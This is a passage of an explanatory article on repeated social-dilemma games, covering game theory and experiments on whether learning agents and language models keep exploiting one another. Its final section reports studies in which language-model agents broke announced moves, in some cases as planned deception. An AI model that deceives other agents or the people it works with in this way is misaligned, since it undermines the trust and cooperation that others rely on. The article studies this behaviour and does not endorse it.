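# Whether repeated interaction leads learning agents to stop exploiting one another

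## What counts as exploitation, as learning and as a horizon?

In a repeated game, the same agents face the same choice several times, and each sees what the others did before choosing again. Economists, biologists and political scientists use such games to study why parties that could gain by cheating one another often refrain. Their usual explanation is that an agent that cheats today will meet its victim again, and the victim can retaliate. Computer programs now play these games too, including language models, which read a description of the game and reply with a move, and reinforcement learners, which adjust their behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward. Whether such agents stop exploiting one another when they meet repeatedly depends a good deal on what counts as exploitation, what counts as learning, and how far ahead the agents have reason to look.

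### The prisoner's dilemma, played by hand

Most of this research uses the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation usually get the credit for it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The game was repeated from the start, since in early 1950 they had colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R. If both defect, each receives the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation T and the cooperator receives the "sucker" payoff S. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. The common choice is T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in a 1984 book. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's.

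| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore better for A whatever B does (it "strictly dominates" cooperation). The same holds for B, so two players who reason this way earn 1 each when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. The game is a social dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, characterises social dilemmas as games with an action that lowers the payoff of the agent who takes it but adds more than that loss to the group's welfare.

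Suppose A and B play the game six times. Each play is a round, and the whole sequence is a match. If A always defects and B always cooperates, A ends with 30 and B with 0, which is lasting exploitation. If both always defect, neither exploits the other, but each ends with only 6. If both always cooperate, each ends with 18.

Exploitation can also end, in one of two ways. After two bad rounds, B may start to defect too, and the match settles into mutual defection. Or A may start to cooperate, and the match settles into mutual cooperation. The table compares these matches, along with a sixth in which the players take turns defecting on each other.

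| Match of six rounds | A earns | B earns | Payoff gap | Joint payoff | Share of cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always defects, B always cooperates | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Both always defect | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0% |
| Both always cooperate | 18 | 18 | 0 | 36 | 100% |
| Two rounds of exploitation, then both defect | 14 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 17% |
| Two rounds of exploitation, then both cooperate | 22 | 12 | 10 | 34 | 83% |
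| A and B take turns at defecting | 15 | 15 | 0 | 30 | 50% |

The last column gives the cooperation rate, a common measure in experiments but a poor guide to exploitation. Exploitation stops after round two in both the fourth and fifth matches, yet the rate is 17% in one and 83% in the other, compared with 50% when exploitation lasts. A rate of 50% can occur both when B loses everything and when the two agents finish level.

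It is better to use two measures together, the payoff gap (A's total minus B's) and the joint payoff (the sum of the two totals). If A alone defects in *a* rounds, B alone in *b* rounds, both cooperate in *c* rounds and both defect in *d* rounds, then the gap is 5(*a* − *b*) and the joint payoff is 6*c* + 5(*a* + *b*) + 2*d*. Only one-sided defection changes the gap. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that announce their moves before making them, also uses the difference in payoffs between agents as its main measure of exploitation. But the gap can be zero when both agents defect throughout and do badly, so the joint payoff is needed too. The joint payoff would mislead on its own, because it falls from 30 to 18 when the victim defends itself by defecting, even though exploitation has ended.

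When the gap is totalled over a whole match, A's gains from exploiting B can cancel out B's gains from exploiting A, as they do when the players take turns, and an early loss stays in the total long after the exploitation has stopped. Measuring the gap each round, or in blocks of a few rounds, deals with both problems.

Three strategies come up again and again in this literature:

- *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the partner's previous move.
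- *Grim trigger* cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the match.
- *Always-defect* defects in every round, whatever has happened.

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger do equally well against always-defect. Each loses the first round, defects from then on, and finishes a six-round match with 5 points to the defector's 10. The two strategies differ when an opponent defects in round one and then cooperates. Tit-for-tat defects in round two, which evens the scores, and both players can cooperate from round three. Grim trigger defects for the rest of the match.

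### Three ways to learn

Tit-for-tat responds to its partner's moves but does not learn, because its rule is the same in round one thousand as in round two. A change in behaviour during a match is therefore weak evidence of learning. Agents can learn in at least three ways, which differ in what changes.

*In-context learning* happens within a match. A language model receives the record of earlier rounds in its prompt, and its next move can depend on that record while its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. Such a model also follows one fixed rule from histories to moves, but it counts as learning if its play moves towards a better reply to this particular partner as evidence comes in. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, distinguishes static play, in which an agent settles on one depth of strategic reasoning and keeps to it, from dynamic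 play, in which it revises its beliefs about the others between rounds. A model can have the full history in its prompt and still play statically, so learning has to be shown rather than assumed.

*Weight learning* changes the agent itself. After a batch of rounds or matches, an algorithm adjusts the parameters of a neural network, or the entries of a table that records how much reward each action has brought, so that actions that bring more reward become more likely. This usually takes many matches. Unlike a fixed opponent, the partner is often learning too, so a reply that was best a thousand matches ago may be a bad one now. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that each agent's environment therefore keeps changing, while standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume a fixed one.

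*Selection* changes the mix of strategies in a population without changing any member's strategy. In the standard model, the replicator dynamics, a strategy's share of the next generation is its present share times its score divided by the population's average score. Suppose a large population is half tit-for-tat and half always-defect, and random pairs play six-round matches. Tit-for-tat earns 18 against another tit-for-tat player and 5 against a defector, an average of 11.5. Always-defect earns 10 against tit-for-tat and 6 against another defector, an average of 8. The population's average is 9.75, so the share of tit-for-tat rises from 50% to 59% in one generation. Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner in a match, but its gains from playing others like itself make up for its losses to defectors. If fewer than one agent in nine starts with tit-for-tat, the strategy dies out.

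A finding about one kind of learning may not hold for the others, because the pressures differ. A language model that turns cooperative by the eighth round has responded to a text, and nobody has yet rewarded or penalised it for the result. If the same model were trained on its payoffs, it might behave differently, particularly if the training consisted of single rounds. Tewolde and colleagues conclude from earlier work on learning agents that independent training on one-shot dilemmas tends to end in defection, the dominant strategy in such games. Selection can make a population more cooperative even if no agent in it has learned anything.

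These kinds of learning can also operate at once. Weis and colleagues describe agents that use the history they have seen to adapt to a partner within a match, while their weights change more slowly from match to match. For such agents, it matters which process produced a given change, since only the weight changes carry over to the next partner.

### Four things called a horizon

Researchers use the word "horizon" for at least four quantities, and an experiment can set each of them separately.

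The plainest is the number of rounds played. This is a fact about the experimenter's code, and the agents may know nothing of it.

Experimenters also differ in what they tell the agents about the end of the game. They may tell them which round is the last (a known end), the chance that another round will follow (a random end), or neither (a hidden end). Teo tests language models on all three versions of one game. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), the code stops every game after at most ten periods, but the prompt omits this limit, so the agents remain uncertain about the end.

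The design of *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* thus combines a short match with a hidden end.

Confusing a game's actual length with what the players know about it can lead to misreading a result. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, correct such a mistake in their own earlier version. Every match of their prisoner's dilemma ran for fifteen rounds, and the prompt gave the current round number but no information about when the match would end. The earlier version nonetheless judged the models against the theoretical prediction for players who know which round is last, which is that they defect throughout. That prediction does not apply to players who don't know when the game will end. Rubinstein (1991) made the general point decades earlier in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, arguing that a good model describes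 the relevant factors as the decision makers perceive them, which need not match the physical rules.

An agent that isn't told when a match will end could still learn this from experience if it trains on thousands of matches of equal length and has some way to count rounds. Weis and colleagues use matches of exactly 100 rounds to approximate an endless game, and consider that long enough for the small networks they train.

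"Horizon" can also mean how much an agent values later rounds. Theorists express this with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A payoff one round ahead counts for δ times its face value, and a payoff two rounds ahead for δ². At δ = 0.9 a point ten rounds away is worth about a third of a point now, and at δ = 0.5 about a thousandth. The same symbol is used for the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows, because it reduces the weight of later payoffs in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash already saw this in his comments on Flood and Dresher's research. With a continuation probability of 0.9, matches last ten rounds on average, and nobody can tell in advance which round will be the last. In practice, an agent's discounting can differ from the continuation probability. A reinforcement learner with δ = 0.5 gives little weight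 to distant rounds even in a match of a thousand rounds, because the discount is part of its algorithm. A language model is given the continuation probability in its prompt and may or may not take it into account.

Finally, the length of training is the number of matches, or of updates to its weights, that an agent goes through before anyone records the result. A reinforcement learner may train on a million matches of ten rounds each. A language model with fixed weights can learn only within the match it is playing, so a ten-round match gives it only ten rounds to learn.

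### Why exploitation or mutual defection may persist

A finite horizon can affect the outcome in two ways that have little to do with each other.

Knowing when a match will end can make defection worthwhile. Suppose A faces grim trigger and both players have cooperated so far. If A defects now, it gains 2 by earning 5 instead of 3, but then loses 2 in every later round by earning 1 instead of 3. With several rounds left, A does worse by defecting. In the last round, defection has no later consequences, so A's best plan is to cooperate until then and defect at the end. If B foresees this, B has no reason to cooperate in the last round either, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. This reasoning, called backward induction, requires players to know, or think they know, when the match ends.

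A finite horizon can also cut learning short, whatever the agents believe about when the game will end. For example, B might tolerate five rounds of exploitation before it begins to defect, A might need five rounds of mutual defection before it tries cooperating, and B might then cooperate too. With these same two agents, an experimenter who stops after five rounds would report exploitation, one who stops after ten would report that the match ended in mutual defection, and one who stops after twenty would report stable cooperation.

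With this distinction in hand, one can define the candidate explanations for exploitation or mutual defection that persists to the end of an experiment:

- A *learning failure*: an agent keeps to its policy although a better reply was available, given its information and its horizon.
- A *horizon effect*: play changes because of how many rounds remain, or because of what the agents believe about later rounds or how much they care about them.
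- *Early stopping*: the experiment ends before learning has settled, so the result describes a stage of the process and not its outcome.
- *Correct learning*: the agents have learned what there was to learn, and defection is their best reply.

Agents that end up in mutual defection may have learned correctly, even though the outcome looks wasteful. Against a partner who will defect whatever happens, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff from 1 to 0, however long the match lasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a pair of always-defectors is in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and that a pair of tit-for-tat players is also in equilibrium if the expected future is long enough. Theory gives the conditions under which cooperation can be an equilibrium, but agents may still defect when those conditions are met.

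The verdict may also differ between two agents in the same match. If A always defects and B always cooperates, A has found the best possible reply, which earns it 5 a round. Only B has failed to learn, because it could have earned 1 a round by defecting.

The record of moves does not always show why agents behave as they do. Suppose two agents, A and B, have defected on each other for fifty rounds and have many more to play. If B always defects, A is doing as well as it can. If B is playing tit-for-tat, A could do better by switching to cooperation. It would lose one point in the first round, but B would cooperate from the next round on, and A would then earn 3 points a round instead of 1. The fifty rounds look identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires a test that changes something, such as the partner or the length of the match.

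## When does theory say that repetition should end exploitation?

An agent that defects on a cooperating partner gains once but may earn less in every later round. Game theorists have derived exact conditions, on the payoffs and on the chance that the match continues, under which the later losses outweigh the gain. These conditions are mild if the match ends at random, but much stricter if the players know which round is last. Even when the conditions hold, mutual defection and lasting exploitation remain possible.

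### The price of a single defection

Suppose A and B both play grim trigger, and after each round another follows with probability δ. If A keeps cooperating, it earns R now, R in the next round with probability δ, R in the round after that with probability δ², and so on. Its expected total is R/(1 − δ).

If A defects now, it earns T once. B then defects for the rest of the match, and A can do no better than defect too, so A earns P in every later round. Those later rounds are worth δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

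R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Moving the terms with δ to one side gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, and so

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A match with that continuation probability lasts two rounds on average, so cooperation does not require long matches. The calculation is the same in every round because, with a random end, the expected number of remaining rounds does not fall as the match goes on.

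A threat deters only if the agent making it would carry it out. In their proof that repetition can support cooperation, Tewolde and colleagues check that agents playing grim trigger would do so. Once either agent has defected, grim trigger has both defect from then on. Since B will defect whatever A does next, A's best reply is to defect too, and the same reasoning applies to B. Strategies form a *subgame perfect equilibrium* if they remain best replies to each other after every possible history, including histories that would never arise if both agents followed them. Above the threshold, a pair of grim-trigger strategies is a subgame perfect equilibrium.

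No other strategy can support mutual cooperation in every round at a lower δ. A player can always secure P by defecting, so no punishment can be harsher than P forever. Milder punishments sustain cooperation only if players are more patient. Against tit-for-tat, A can defect once and then return to cooperation, earning 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. A gains nothing from this only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, so δ must be at least two thirds.

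The condition is easier to read as T − R ≤ (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ), where δ/(1 − δ) is the expected number of rounds after the present one. The gain from one defection, T − R, must not exceed the loss in each later round, R − P, times the expected number of those rounds.

This explains why some dilemmas are much harder than others. In the Diner's Dilemma that Shi and colleagues give to language models, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner who eats it and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Each diner ends with 5 − 2 = 3 if all five order the cheap dish, and with 10 − 8 = 2 if all order the expensive one. A lone diner who orders the expensive dish pays a fifth of a bill of 16 and ends with 6.8, while the other four end with 1.8. That diner gains 3.8 by defecting once and then loses only 1 in each round of punishment. The threshold is therefore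 high, at (6.8 − 3)/(6.8 − 2), or about 0.79, which means an expected match of about five rounds.

The formula gives the following thresholds for this game and others the two teams use. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers are tempted to undercut each other's price. In the trust game, one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns.

| Game | Lone defector (T) | All cooperate (R) | All defect (P) | Threshold δ | Average match at the threshold |
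|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with 5, 3, 1, 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 rounds |
| Traveler's dilemma (Tewolde and colleagues) | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.3 rounds |
| Public goods, three players (Tewolde and colleagues) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 rounds |
| Trust game, second player (Tewolde and colleagues) | 20 | 10 | 4 | 0.63 | 2.7 rounds |
| Public goods, five players (Shi and colleagues) | 11 | 7.5 | 5 | 0.58 | 2.4 rounds |
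| Diner's Dilemma, five players (Shi and colleagues) | 6.8 | 3 | 2 | 0.79 | 4.8 rounds |

Tewolde and colleagues set δ at 0.8, which is well above the thresholds for their own games but would only just meet the threshold for the Diner's Dilemma.

The same logic can work between strangers if everyone's record is public. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a game in which an agent can give up c to give another agent a larger benefit b, and no pair meets twice. They prove that if all agents see all past actions, cooperation can be an equilibrium when the discount factor is at least c/b. The grim-trigger formula gives the same threshold when T = b, R = b − c and P = 0.

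### Ten rounds with a known end

Now suppose A and B know that the match ends after round ten. Nothing follows round ten, so both defect in it. Defecting in round nine then brings no extra punishment, so both defect there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Each player ends with 10 points instead of the 30 that steady cooperation would have earned.

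Cooperation also unravels if the players start by cooperating in every round and then adjust their strategies in turn. If B plays grim trigger, A earns 32 by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, 2 more than by cooperating throughout. If B does the same, each earns 28. A can then earn 30 by defecting from round nine, and once B follows, each earns 26. Each time, the player who defects a round earlier gains 2 points, but after the other follows, both have 2 points less than before the change. This continues until both defect from the first round.

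A longer match does not help, because the argument works equally well starting from round 10,000. The result also does not depend on subgame perfection, which is a stricter standard than Nash equilibrium. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* notes that every Nash equilibrium leads to defection in every round if the number of rounds is fixed.

The argument, however, depends on several assumptions. The single game must have only one equilibrium. Both players must know which round is last, and each must be sure that the other maximises its payoff and that the other is sure of the same about them. They must also be able to treat the last round differently from the rest, and must take every gain, however small. Theorists have found that cooperation can return when any one of these assumptions fails.

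### How cooperation can survive a known end

Benoit and Krishna studied repeated games in which a single round has more than one equilibrium. In these games, players can use the better equilibrium as a reward and the worse one as a punishment, even in the last round. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) lists Benoit and Krishna's result among the established ways around backward induction.

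For example, a prisoner's dilemma could include a third move, "withdraw". A player who withdraws always loses 2, and a player who stays while the other withdraws loses 3. Mutual defection, which gives each player 1, is still an equilibrium, and mutual withdrawal, which gives each −2, is now another. In a two-round match, the players can agree to cooperate in round one and defect in round two, but to withdraw in round two if either defected in round one. A player who defects in round one gets 5 − 2 = 3, while one who keeps to the plan gets 3 + 1 = 4. This plan doesn't work in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, which has no second equilibrium to use as a threat.

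A small doubt about the partner can be enough to sustain cooperation in a finitely repeated game. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) suppose that A is an ordinary payoff maximiser, but B assigns a small probability to A being able to play only tit-for-tat. If A ever defects after B has cooperated, B learns for certain that A is a payoff maximiser. By backward induction, both then defect and earn P for the rest of the match, so A loses all the cooperation that might have followed. While many rounds remain, A does better to play as tit-for-tat would, and B, foreseeing this, has reason to cooperate as well.

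Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit, which depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the match. Their proof also implies that, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, A will imitate tit-for-tat with certainty whenever more than 6/q + 2 rounds remain.

If q is 0.1, that is 62 rounds. In a match of 1,000 rounds, nobody defects before the last 63, unless the players are in an equilibrium when another would be better for both. The same bound guarantees nothing in a match of ten rounds. Kreps and colleagues stress that their bounds are loose. In one example, the bound allows defection in the last ten rounds, but they expect it only in the last one. Short matches may therefore be more cooperative than the theorem can establish. Andreoni and Miller tested the model on people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's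 Dilemma*, and it appeared to predict their play well.

Kreps and colleagues find that both players can still gain by acting as if A might be a tit-for-tat player, even if B knows that A is a payoff maximiser and A knows that B knows this. B only has to be unsure whether A knows that B knows.

This flexibility makes results hard to predict. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, show that the outcome depends on which kind of irrational partner the players think they might face. Varying the kind, while keeping its probability tiny, can support nearly every outcome that is possible in an endless game. Small doubts about a partner's rationality can therefore restore unequal bargains as well as cooperation.

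Doubt about which round is last has a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. "Common knowledge" means that both players know the number, both know that the other knows it, and so on. If an experimenter tells each agent which round is last, but not that the others have been told too, the conditions for backward induction are not quite met.

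Neyman avoids the backward-induction result by limiting how complex strategies can be. A player using tit-for-tat has to remember only the partner's last move, but a player who uses tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth must also count the rounds. If both players are limited to strategies too simple for counting to the end of the match, neither can single out the last round, and the first step of backward induction fails. How far this applies to an artificial agent depends on its design. A small network without a round counter may be limited in this way, whereas a language model with "round 10 of 10" in its prompt does not need to count.

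Radner's approach, which Salizzoni and colleagues also discuss, relaxes the definition of equilibrium to require only that no player can gain more than some small amount by deviating. Against grim trigger in a ten-round match, the best deviation brings 32 points, while cooperation brings 30. Whether players cooperate to the end depends on whether they are willing to forgo the extra 2 points. In a 100-round match the gain is still 2 points, but cooperation brings 300.

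### Finite matches in work from 2026

Two papers from 2026 add conditions under which even a very short match can support cooperation. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, changes what a player can choose. In his "simple Nash equilibrium", a player picks one probability of following a rule, here grim trigger, and must use that same probability at every point in the match. He proves that for two players in a match of H rounds, following grim trigger with certainty is such an equilibrium exactly when

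(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R).

The factor of 2 arises because a rare lapse falls, on average, in the middle of the game. Suppose B always follows grim trigger, and A follows it with a probability slightly below 1. A's first lapse is then about equally likely to fall in any of the H rounds, so on average (H − 1)/2 rounds remain after it. A gains T − R once by lapsing and loses at least R − P in each remaining round. If A lapses more often, its first lapse tends to come earlier, and it loses more. A therefore never gains overall by lapsing if the average loss, (R − P)(H − 1)/2, is at least T − R.

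With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition is 2(H − 1) ≥ 4, which holds for three or more rounds. Seven gives a corresponding condition for public-goods games with any number of players. The Diner's Dilemma has the same structure, since ordering a cheap meal leaves the diner worse off but lowers everyone's share of the bill. The condition for that game requires nine rounds.

Backward induction depends on a player being able to defect in the last round without defecting earlier. The theorem removes that option, because a player who wants to defect in round three must accept a greater chance of defecting in rounds one and two as well. This does not refute backward induction, since an agent that can save its defection for the last round still gains by doing so. The result is therefore relevant to agents that apply one rule throughout, and an agent that defects only near the end of a match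 is probably not applying one.

Salizzoni and colleagues let players act freely but add a neutral intermediary, with whom every player may place a deposit after each round. When the match ends, the intermediary returns all deposits except those of the first player who departed from the agreed plan. After any departure, all players also revert to the equilibrium of the one-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

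Consider a match of three rounds with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, no discounting, and a deposit of 1 point after each of the first two rounds:

- In round three, a cooperator earns 3 and gets back 2, for a total of 5. A defector earns 5 and gets nothing back. The two are level, and a slightly larger deposit makes cooperation strictly better.
- In round two, with 1 point already deposited, keeping to the plan brings 3 in each of the two remaining rounds and the return of that point, or 7 altogether. Defecting brings 5 and then 1.
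- In round one, keeping to the plan brings 9, and defecting brings 5 + 1 + 1 = 7.

The deposit deters defection in the last round, when there are no future rounds to do so. Salizzoni and colleagues show that the sum at stake at the end must be at least T − R, the gain from defecting in the last round, however long the match and however patient the players. For most of the prisoner's dilemmas they take from earlier research, a match of two or three rounds is long enough.

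More generally, if the threat of returning to a single-game equilibrium supports an outcome by a clear margin in an endless match, the deposits can reproduce that outcome in a long enough finite match. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, no number of rounds will help if the players value future payoffs too little to meet the grim-trigger threshold. The scheme also needs an intermediary that can see every move, hold the money and follow a refund rule fixed in advance, none of which repetition alone provides.

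### What the folk theorem leaves open

The general result behind the grim-trigger calculation is the *folk theorem*, which Fudenberg and Maskin state for infinitely repeated games. If the players are patient enough, any combination of average payoffs that meets two conditions is the result of some equilibrium. The payoffs must be feasible, meaning that some pattern of play produces them on average, and each player must get more than it could secure against opponents trying to minimize its payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that with two players this also holds for subgame perfect equilibrium. With three or more, they need an extra condition, which makes it possible to reward players for carrying out punishments.

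In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always get at least P, the payoff for mutual defection, by defecting. P is usually set to 1, so any pattern of play that gives both players an average of more than 1 per round can be an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3 per round, is one of many such patterns.

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium at any value of δ, so raising δ adds equilibria without removing this one. Tewolde and colleagues note that permanent, unconditional defection remains a subgame perfect equilibrium in their repeated games, and Zhu and colleagues say the same of their game between strangers.

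Unequal equilibria matter more for exploitation. Suppose both players cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds A defects and B cooperates. A earns 3 and 5 in turn, an average of 4, and B earns 3 and 0, an average of 1.5. Permanent mutual defection would bring each player only 1 a round, so the pattern can be an equilibrium if each player answers any departure from it with permanent defection. B falls 5 points further behind A in every even round but would earn less by refusing to go along.

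The pattern requires more patience than mutual cooperation. B is most tempted to break it in the odd rounds, when defecting brings 5 immediately and keeping to the pattern means B gets 0 in the next round. The same calculation as before gives a threshold of about 0.84, or an expected match of a little over six rounds. If the two players instead take turns exploiting each other, the threshold is 0.25, which is lower than for mutual cooperation.

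A cannot defect on a cooperating B in every round, because B would earn 0 and could secure 1 by defecting. If the remaining rounds are mutually cooperative, A can exploit B in at most two rounds out of three, which leaves B with an average of 1 per round and A with about 4.3. Very patient players can sustain outcomes as close to that limit as A likes. Extortion strategies against learning agents rely on the same range of unequal outcomes that still give B at least 1.

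In a single prisoner's dilemma, exploitation is never an equilibrium because the victim would do better to defect. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, which leaves no payoff gap. Repetition makes mutual cooperation possible, but it can also make it rational for an agent to tolerate exploitation indefinitely. A payoff gap that lasts for hundreds of rounds therefore does not by itself show that the victim has failed to learn.

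### From equilibrium to learning

We can know that an equilibrium exists without knowing how agents that start elsewhere would reach it, and the threshold for δ is a poor guide to how likely it is that they will.

Suppose A must choose between grim trigger and always-defect without knowing which of the two B has chosen. If B always defects, A loses 1 point in the first round by playing grim trigger instead of defecting. If B plays grim trigger, A gains 2/(1 − δ) − 4 points by playing it too. At δ = 0.5 that gain is zero, so A gains nothing by cooperating even if it is certain that B will. At δ = 0.6 the gain is 1 point, and A must believe B is at least 50% likely to cooperate. The required probability falls to one in seven at δ = 0.8 and one in seventeen at δ = 0.9. Just above the threshold of δ = 0.5, cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but only a very trusting agent would try it. A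 longer expected future helps mainly by making the possible loss from trying cooperation small relative to the possible gain.

Experiments show that agents may not reach full cooperation even when it is an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, public reputations, mediators and contracts can each support full cooperation in equilibrium. They then had six language models play in every combination, with instructions to maximise their own points. On a scale from universal defection (0%) to universal cooperation (100%), the average payoff was 59% with repetition, 23% with the fullest version of reputation and 80% with contracts. All of these arrangements permit full cooperation in theory, so the differences must come from how the models play.

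Learners can also cooperate where theory gives them no lasting reason to. Salizzoni and colleagues cite an argument that cooperation between learning algorithms may reflect incomplete exploration, in which the algorithms have not yet tried the defection that would give them a higher payoff. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) traces the success of cooperation in Axelrod's best-known simulation to the limited set of strategies that Axelrod allowed, which left the game with many cooperative equilibria and no equilibrium of pure defection. When Nachbar simulated selection in matches of fixed length and kept the equilibria of the finite game intact, defectors eventually exploited the cooperators and drove them out, but partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first. A simulation stopped during such a period would have shown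 cooperation that was not going to last.

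## Do language models stop exploiting one another within ten rounds?

Language models did not stop exploiting one another within ten rounds in the most direct test so far. Shi and colleagues put agents based on three language models into groups of five and had each group play the same game ten times. In a game about sharing a restaurant bill, a lone agent running Llama earned far less than its partners. But Llama came out ahead in another group, and in some games models changed their play after a single bad round, sometimes toward cooperation and sometimes away from it.

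### How a match worked

The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, and they played six games:

- *Diner's Dilemma*: the bill-splitting game from the previous section, in which ordering the cheap dish is cooperation.
- *Public Goods*: each player puts up to five tokens into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally.
- *Tragedy of the Commons*: each player catches up to five fish, and nobody keeps any if the group catches more than fifteen.
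- *Volunteer's Dilemma*: a volunteer gets nothing and everyone else gets 1, but all lose 5 if nobody volunteers.
- *El Farol Bar*: going out pays 10 if fewer than half the group goes and costs 5 otherwise, while staying home pays nothing.
- *Weakest Link*: effort is costly, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group.

At the start of each round, each agent privately wrote down the action it planned to take and the action it planned to announce. The agents then made their announcements one after another, but the announcements weren't binding. After seeing all five, each agent privately chose its real action. It then saw what every agent had announced, done and earned, and rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5, with a sentence or two of explanation.

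In 18 conditions, all five agents used the same model, and in another 108, one or two used a different model from the rest. Each condition had 20 matches and 1,000 individual decisions.

The private plans help distinguish planned lies from changes of mind. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT planned one dish, announced the other and ordered as planned in 96.6% of its decisions. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, only 4.5% of its broken announcements matched a plan to deceive. Shi and colleagues caution that a plan is text the model generated on request and may not reflect the computation behind the model's choice.

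*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, provides a rough baseline without repetition. It tested nine models on one-shot versions of the same six games and found that they broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. In the repeated games, the average rate of broken announcements across the 18 single-model conditions fell from 70% in the first round to 50% in the second and 44% in the tenth, so most of the drop came after one round. The two studies are hard to compare directly because they used different models and because the researchers wrote the announcements in the one-shot games.

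### What the agents knew about later rounds

The printed prompts contain the rules, the number of other agents and an instruction to maximise the outcome. They do not mention a further round, the chance of one or the total number of rounds. An agent planning its first move therefore has no reason to expect a second, and in a single play of the Diner's Dilemma the expensive dish is the dominant choice. From round two, the planning prompt includes the agent's notes on its "previous interactions with these players", so it can infer that the game repeats, but not when it will end. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a comparison of 25 models, instead specifies ten rounds in its prompts from the outset.

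The agents also carried little history between rounds, since only the trust scores and short assessments of the other players passed into the next plan. One assessment in the paper was "Announced CHEAP but defected to EXPENSIVE". An agent's own past orders and earnings were not carried over unless it wrote them down, so an agent that had lost money for four straight rounds might have had no record of its total losses.

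### One Llama agent among four others

In the Diner's Dilemma, each diner earns 3 under mutual cooperation and 2 under mutual defection. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT agents averaged 0.82 a round, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, Llama averaged 0.02 and the Claude agents 2.62. In both groups, Llama earned less than it would have under mutual defection, and its partners earned more.

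All diners pay the same share of the bill, so two diners' payoffs in a round can differ only in how much they enjoy their food. The expensive dish brings 5 points more enjoyment than the cheap one, so dividing the average payoff gap by 5 gives the difference between how often each side ordered the cheap dish. That difference is 31 percentage points among GPT agents, where the payoff gap is 1.55, and 52 among Claude agents, where it is 2.60.

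A second equation gives the actual shares. A diner who switches from the expensive dish to the cheap one loses 5 in enjoyment and saves 1.2, a fifth of the difference in price, for a net loss of 3.8. Each of the other four who switches saves that diner another 1.2. If Llama orders the cheap dish in a share *l* of rounds and its partners do so in a share *m*, Llama's average payoff is

2 − 3.8*l* + 4.8*m*.

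Setting this equal to 0.82, with *l* − *m* = 0.31, gives *l* = 0.31 and *m* = 0. For the Claude group, *l* = 0.52 and *m* = 0. So Llama ordered the cheap dish in about three rounds in ten among GPT agents and about five in ten among Claude agents, while its partners almost never ordered it.

The same method works for all twelve groups that mixed Llama with another model. (With two agents in the minority, the coefficients become 2.6 and 3.6.)

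| Minority | Majority | Minority earns | Majority earns | Minority orders cheap | Majority orders cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Llama, announcing first | Four GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 | 31% | 0% |
| One Llama, announcing last | Four GPT | 0.23 | 2.68 | 58% | 9% |
| Two Llama | Three GPT | 4.38 | 1.53 | 33% | 90% |
| One Llama, announcing first | Four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 | 52% | 0% |
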